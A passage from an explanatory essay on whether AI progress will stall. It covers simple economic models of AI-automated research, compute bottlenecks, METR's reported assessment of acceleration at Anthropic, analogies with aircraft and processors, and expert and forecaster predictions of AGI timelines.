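| Good training data runs out | Simulations, self-generated data, methods that need less data |
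| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency |
| Large pre-trained networks aren't enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Groups of AIs, learning from experiments |
| Evaluation problem | AI that creates tests and helps human judges |
| People slow AI down deliberately | Economic and military competition |

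They don't estimate how likely any of these is to stop progress. The third route matters most for the ceiling argument, because a group could surpass people even if none of its members did. OpenAI's 10,000 agents are an early example. But someone still has to judge what the group produces, so this route doesn't avoid the evaluation problem.

The evidence against a ceiling is strong for board games and formal mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly. It is fairly good for tasks like recognising photographs, where people can judge answers more easily than produce them. There is little evidence either way for long experiments or for judgements that take years to prove right or wrong, and superintelligence would have to beat people at those too.

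## Will AI that does AI research prevent a plateau?

People have supplied nearly all the ideas that improved AI so far. If AI systems could supply them too, each better system would help to build the next, and progress might continue even after companies stopped adding researchers and chips. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues quote him in their study of the economics of self-improvement, but they reply that the explosion may not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

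### A model of the loop

Economists often describe research with a formula of this kind:

growth rate of A = R^p × A^(−q)

Here A is the quality of AI methods. When A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result. R is research effort, and p measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. With p at 0.6, twice the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The last number, q, measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

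If a fixed number of people do the research, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises. If AI does all of it, methods that are twice as good let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(p − q), so growth speeds up if p is larger than q and slows if p is smaller.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(q − p) times as long as the one before. If p is 0.6, this factor is 0.93 when q is 0.5 and 1.15 when q is 0.8. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes a year.

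| Who does the research | q | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.5 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years |
| AI | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years |
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| A fixed number of people | 0.8 | 1.74 times as long | 344 years |

Ten doublings make methods about 1,000 times better. In the first row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 15 years. Methods can't improve without limit, so the formula must become inaccurate before then.

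The second row matters more for a plateau. A loop too weak to keep up its own pace can still delay a stall for a long time. Suppose the supply of chips stops growing, better methods alone initially add about six points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every doubling of A adds the same number of points. If q is 0.8, the yearly gain falls to two points, slow enough to count as a stall, in about two and a half years if a fixed number of people do the research and in about ten years if AI does it.

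### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded that new ideas were getting harder to find in farming, medicine, computer chips and the American economy as a whole. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the mid-2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

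It would be easy to take this as proof that the AI loop must fizzle out. But it shows only that q is above zero, and the loop depends on whether q is larger than p. When progress keeps a steady pace, R^p must be rising as fast as A^q, so

q ÷ p = doublings of research effort ÷ doublings of A

For chips, an 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, so q is about a fifth of p. If chips had been able to do chip research, their progress would have sped up. For the American economy, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Productivity rose by roughly a quarter in that time, which is a third of a doubling, so q is about three times p. A feedback loop with that ratio would soon fade.

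We can do the same calculation for AI, although with worse data. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that staff at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. If research effort has therefore tripled each year, the answer depends on which estimate of better methods is right:

| Yearly improvement in methods | q ÷ p | If AI did all the research |
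|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.2 | Progress slows |
| 3 times | 1.0 | Pace stays the same |
| 10 times | 0.5 | Progress speeds up |

All three are published estimates, so the historical record can't tell us whether a fully automated loop would speed up or slow down.

### Could a shortage of chips block the loop?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips no matter how fast they think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

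How much a shortage would matter depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that AI increases the amount of thinking 100-fold while the number of experiments stays the same. If research needs both in fairly fixed proportions, as baking needs both a cook and an oven, then progress might follow

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ thinking + 0.5 ÷ experiments)

and all that extra thinking would make it only twice as fast. If careful thought can take the place of many experiments, progress might instead follow √(thinking × experiments), which would make it ten times as fast.

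In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, by checking how AI companies had shifted their budgets as the price of computing changed relative to salaries. One way of setting up the data suggested that they can easily replace each other, while another suggested that they hardly can. Experiments may also need to be large, because the next idea like the transformer might show little advantage in small ones.

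OpenAI's own figures are weak evidence that chips aren't yet the main constraint. In November, OpenAI reported a survey that asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Few researchers would give up that much computing power if it were all that held them back, but the trade was hypothetical. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), but more computing power had also become available by then. OpenAI expects that computing power could matter more as other obstacles shrink.

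### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how much methods and computing had improved, the company's spending on AI agents, and surveys of its staff. They also held about 15 interviews.

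METR's main figure, a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence. Overall, they judged that the pace had about doubled, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

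Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The speed-up is much harder to see in the best public models. Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than leading. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so the public frontier doesn't show a doubling of the pace. OpenAI's reading of the index is only slightly steeper.

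METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without its help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

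Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than this. Those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from quick polls on the company's chat system and because a gain in one person's speed doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. In the simple model with p at 0.6, a twelvefold rise in research effort would make progress 4.4 times as fast, and a threefold rise is enough to explain the figure of 1.9.

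Anthropic's code output also suggests a more modest gain. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers became more than twice as productive, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. That assumption is doubtful, since people write more code when it takes less effort, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

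METR saw no sign that methods, computing or data would become a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Even if METR is right, a year without a significant bottleneck doesn't rule out a plateau that begins in 2028 or 2030.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report of about 100 pages, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement published by ETV Bharat that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

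A company has a motive to exaggerate its progress shortly before it sells shares. But METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain its conclusion. The 1.9 figure is probably a fair description of Anthropic's test scores, but it is less certain that AI caused most of the change, because the public can't see the evidence for that.

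### How much research can the agents do?

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude does. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction, with a person supervising. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, projected from this trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

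That forecast assumes the remaining tasks aren't much harder than those AI has already taken over. OpenAI's figures suggest that some are. Between August and October, its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They could launch a training run without help 35% of the time.

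The agents have also improved more at long tasks than at doing short ones dependably. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, their success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. We can draw a curve through each month's two rates, using the simplified formula for METR's time horizon:

| | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
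|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two data points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the October figure agrees with the 16 minutes that Naam calculated separately in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The calculation also shows why people reading the same data can disagree. Task lengths more than double in seven months at 50% success but hardly change at 80%, the level Naam uses.

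Differences in expertise may explain much of the 33-fold gap that Naam finds between benchmark estimates and OpenAI's real figure. He explains that METR bases its task lengths on people with general programming skill, and that an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three times. Google's nine-minute figure comes from a single period, so it can't show a trend.

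An agent that fails half the time can still speed up research if its work is easy to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. If checking takes 15 minutes and the person has to do the whole task after a failure, the task takes an average of 15 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 112 minutes of the person's time, which makes them 1.6 times as fast. With March's success rate of 23% on tasks of this length, they would have been 1.2 times as fast. If checking takes 90 minutes, the person would be faster working alone. OpenAI's researchers complain that agents sometimes produce "AI slop" that needs close review.

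Even so, they find the agents very useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that in one small poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a 2024 model and an experienced human engineer. In October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their research went faster.

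The agents are weakest at coming up with ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pre-training researchers said that people had thought of every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The change in pre-training is real, but the evidence for it comes from the memories of a few researchers at one company.

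### How a speed-up and a weak loop can both be true

Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't prove that AI can keep speeding itself up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, according to Naam, and they leave open how much came from AI. This needn't contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. Anthropic could still have hired more people, or bought more chips for experiments and for running its agents. Money spent on agents is also hard to classify, because an economist would count it as an extra input while METR would count it as use of AI.

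Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much coding agents help engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling research productivity takes about eight points, compared with five at 15%. They stress that both estimates are rough and that the actual gain has been rising.

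In their model, each new point takes 15% more research effort if progress is to keep its pace. At 14 points a year, the effort needed grows by a factor of 1.15¹⁴, or about sevenfold, each year. AI supplies growth of 1.09¹⁴, or 3.3-fold. If researchers and chips together also triple, total effort grows tenfold, so progress speeds up even though the loop is weak. If the companies stopped adding researchers and chips, total effort would grow only 3.3-fold and progress would slow down, even with the same help from AI.

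A speed-up can also come from improving a part of the work that soon can't be improved much further. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If it cuts that stage's compute to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55, and training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold cut to the same stage lowers the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, as with code that makes chips run faster. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can at best become twice as fast.

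The loop could also improve some skills and not others. Finding better training methods mostly takes programming and mathematics, and AI is improving quickly at both. The loop could therefore speed up without AI getting much better at judgement or other work that is hard to score.

On the other hand, AI can strengthen the research loop by earning money. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to improve them further. Cunningham and colleagues left this second loop out of their 15% and 9% estimates because it works more slowly, but it makes a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, so the second loop is clearly running. It can't continue at that speed, because spending on chips would soon exceed what any economy could pay. Once that spending slows, it will be much easier to tell from the pace of progress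 how strong the research loop is on its own.

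## What do other technologies and expert forecasts say about the odds?

Nobody can yet measure the research loop well, so people often estimate the chance of a stall by looking at how earlier technologies developed or by asking experts. The answers depend heavily on which technology they pick and how they word the question.

### The S-curve

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. On a chart, this looks like a stretched letter S. A simple formula for it is

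x = L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

where x is performance, L is the limit and t is the time in years. Performance starts at 1 and at first roughly doubles every year.

| Year | No limit | Limit of 100,000 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

In year 5 the three columns are almost the same, although one technology is about to level off and another never will. A technology that has reached a tenth of its limit is only about 10% below the exponential. Measurements of AI, such as METR's time horizons, are far too imprecise to detect a gap that small. The straight line on the Epoch index since 2024 doesn't show whether progress will level off either, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

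The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over, in "a cascade of S-curves" that adds up to exponential growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this kind of reasoning back to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the world's coal output, which had been doubling about every ten years, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Coal output has grown roughly tenfold since 1904, whereas doubling every decade would have multiplied it by about 4,000. Fisher and Severini think the debate over AI's future rests more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. That is a fair criticism of arguments from analogy, but less so of estimates based on the supply of chips and data.

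### Passenger aircraft and processors

The speed of passenger aircraft is a clear example of a plateau. It rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, according to a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, 2026). Drag increases steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel.

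Faster airliners were possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as ordinary jets, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the one before. Going from 250 to 500 knots cuts a journey of 3,000 nautical miles from 12 hours to 6, while going from 500 to 1,000 knots saves only 3 more hours and costs far more.

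Processors also hit a limit, but their makers found a way round it. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Intel's chips went from 5 million in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, and the fastest desktop chips today reach only about 6 billion. The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the amount of charge it stores per volt. Making transistors 30% smaller used to cut both capacitance and voltage by 30% and allow a clock speed 1.4 times as high. Each transistor then used 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 times as much power. Twice as many fitted on the chip, so the total heat stayed the same. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same changes would have doubled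 the heat every time.

Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead. Graphics chips took this furthest, with thousands of simple processing units, so total computing power kept rising. But extra processors help only with work that can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can make it at most ten times faster.

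As with aircraft, each further gain in AI takes much more spending than the last, and customers may eventually decide that the next one isn't worth the price. But nobody knows of a level of ability at which the cost of AI jumps, as the cost of flying does near the speed of sound. Later gains may also be more valuable than earlier ones, since an AI that can complete a month-long project could replace a new employee, while one that can do only an hour's work needs somebody to manage it. Like processor makers, AI developers have already changed methods once, with the move to reasoning models, and the new method also works much better for some tasks than others.

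The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technology:

| Technology | What levelled off | What kept improving |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger aircraft | Speed, about 1960 | Fuel burned per passenger |
| Processors | Clock speed, mid-2000s | Total computing power |

Readers can find support in the table for either a plateau (middle column) or continued progress (last column). A fairer test would list many technologies in advance, fix one measure for each, and count how many stalled. AI Impacts did something similar with its 38 historical trends, but it was looking for jumps rather than stalls.

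### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues describe four ways AI could develop by 2030, and Bengio and colleagues include them in the *International AI Safety Report*. The last column gives the length of coding task that AI would complete more than half the time in mid-2030.

| Scenario | How it comes about | AI in 2030 | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Larger training runs and more reasoning stop helping, or chips or investment run short, and no major new idea arrives | Does short tasks with a lot of human support | 4 hours |
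| Progress slows | Current methods mature, weaknesses such as learning on the job remain, and investors see lower returns | Useful assistant | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Computing power and data keep growing, and old or new methods fix many weaknesses | Expert collaborator | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Growth continues, breakthroughs arrive, and AI does more of the research | Human-level remote worker | Over a month |

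Each scenario has a historical comparison. Aircraft speed illustrates a stall. Antibiotic discovery illustrates a slowdown, as it was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed once researchers had made the easy finds. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, illustrates continued progress. DNA sequencing illustrates acceleration, as its cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 when new methods replaced old ones. Hobbs and colleagues chose these four cases to fit the scenarios, so the cases don't show how common each outcome is.

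They deliberately give no probabilities. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some thought progress could halt. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and none in which it has stopped.

The OECD's stall scenario is already out of date. It uses evidence up to October 2025 and has AI levelling off soon afterwards, with the coding tasks it can complete only doubling in length, to the four hours in the table. In February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of METR's range was five hours. A stall could still begin later. Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention that rapid progress could continue until 2027 and then plateau.

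### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasters do give probabilities, mostly for the arrival of AGI. Here are the dates by which several groups think there is a 50% chance:

| Forecasters | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass four tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
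| AI researchers, December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beat strong professionals in every desk job | 2047 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Beat strong professionals in every desk job | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Do every occupation | 2098 |

Between 1,800 and 1,900 people had made forecasts on each of the two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The easier question includes the video game Montezuma's Revenge, on which DeepMind's early Atari program scored zero. The harder question requires a robot as well as a capable model, which probably explains some of the four-year gap.

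The fourth and fifth rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed the institute's panel from 20 April to 11 May. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as a person, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

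Both groups put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%, and the dates in the table assume that it does. On that assumption, the experts give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. If we include the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the year by which the experts give it a 50% chance of arriving moves from 2050 to the late 2050s.

The third and last rows cover researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, all of whom had published in leading journals or conferences in 2023. About 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are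 optimistic about the field.

The 56-year gap between tasks and occupations is hard to justify. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different participants in 2023, and the dates were even further apart, at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The survey asked when machines could do each occupation, whether or not anyone used them, which conflicts with the interpretation in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* that the gap is a delay between AI being able to do the work and society changing. The wording seems to have changed people's answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier date gets far more publicity.

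The same forecast can also give very different dates for AGI, depending on how AGI is defined. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and AI can do none of them in 2030, but every five years it learns to do half of those that remain. AGI would then arrive in 2035 if it means AI that can do half of the occupations, about 2047 if it means 90%, and around 2080 if it means all of them.

Cybernews used a less demanding definition of AGI when it surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed. With so few respondents, even a random sample could easily be off by eight percentage points.

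The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder" rather than AGI. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automated coding in 2027, but the group later moved its central estimates back by several years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier. An Automated Coder could arrive long before AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition also covers the work of lawyers, managers and teachers.

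### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite a more recent forecast that gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 75% on the easier FrontierMath problems by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

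In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance of 30% or less and another quarter 81% or more. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about a year after the survey.

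The same thing happened with METR's time horizon at 80% success. When the spring 2026 survey began, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys also moved earlier each time. The year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters had used the evidence well, new evidence should have moved the date later about as often as earlier. But three moves in the same direction could be chance, and different people answered each time.

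Company leaders have tended to err the other way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had come true at Anthropic and some other companies, but it was far from true of programmers in general. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In September 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on the Epoch index. Amodei has also worded Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI more loosely, saying it "could" arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027", which is nearly impossible to score.

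These errors are compatible because the experts mostly forecast test scores, while the leaders mostly forecast what AI would do in the world. Test scores have risen faster than AI's usefulness at work. The experts' mistakes are therefore good evidence that their forecasts of future test scores are too low, but weaker evidence that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI, which would have to do nearly every desk job.

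### Does anyone forecast a stall?

None of these AGI questions is about whether progress will stall. Two people might both answer 2050 even if one expects slow, steady progress and the other expects a ten-year plateau followed by a new idea.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute came closer by describing slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030, but it offered no option for a stall. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" in 2030. This isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that progress would fall between moderate and rapid might also expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After criticism, the institute corrected its wording on this point in *Introducing LEAP*.

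In a Cybernews survey of researchers, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives 69.6% for superintelligence. But 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample must have given both answers, so many of these researchers seem to expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

Taken together, two of the panel's answers about METR's time horizon are the closest thing to a stall forecast. The median expert expected the time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but only eight hours by 2030, a doubling time of almost three years. As a rule of thumb, a doubling corresponds to five points on the Epoch index, so this pace would be less than two points a year, slow enough to count as a stall. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, or about four points a year.

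The experts probably didn't mean to predict a stall. The medians for separate questions don't have to fit together into one forecast, and some panellists may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. A more direct way to find out whether they expect a stall would be to ask if the best score on the Epoch index will rise by six points or less between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030.
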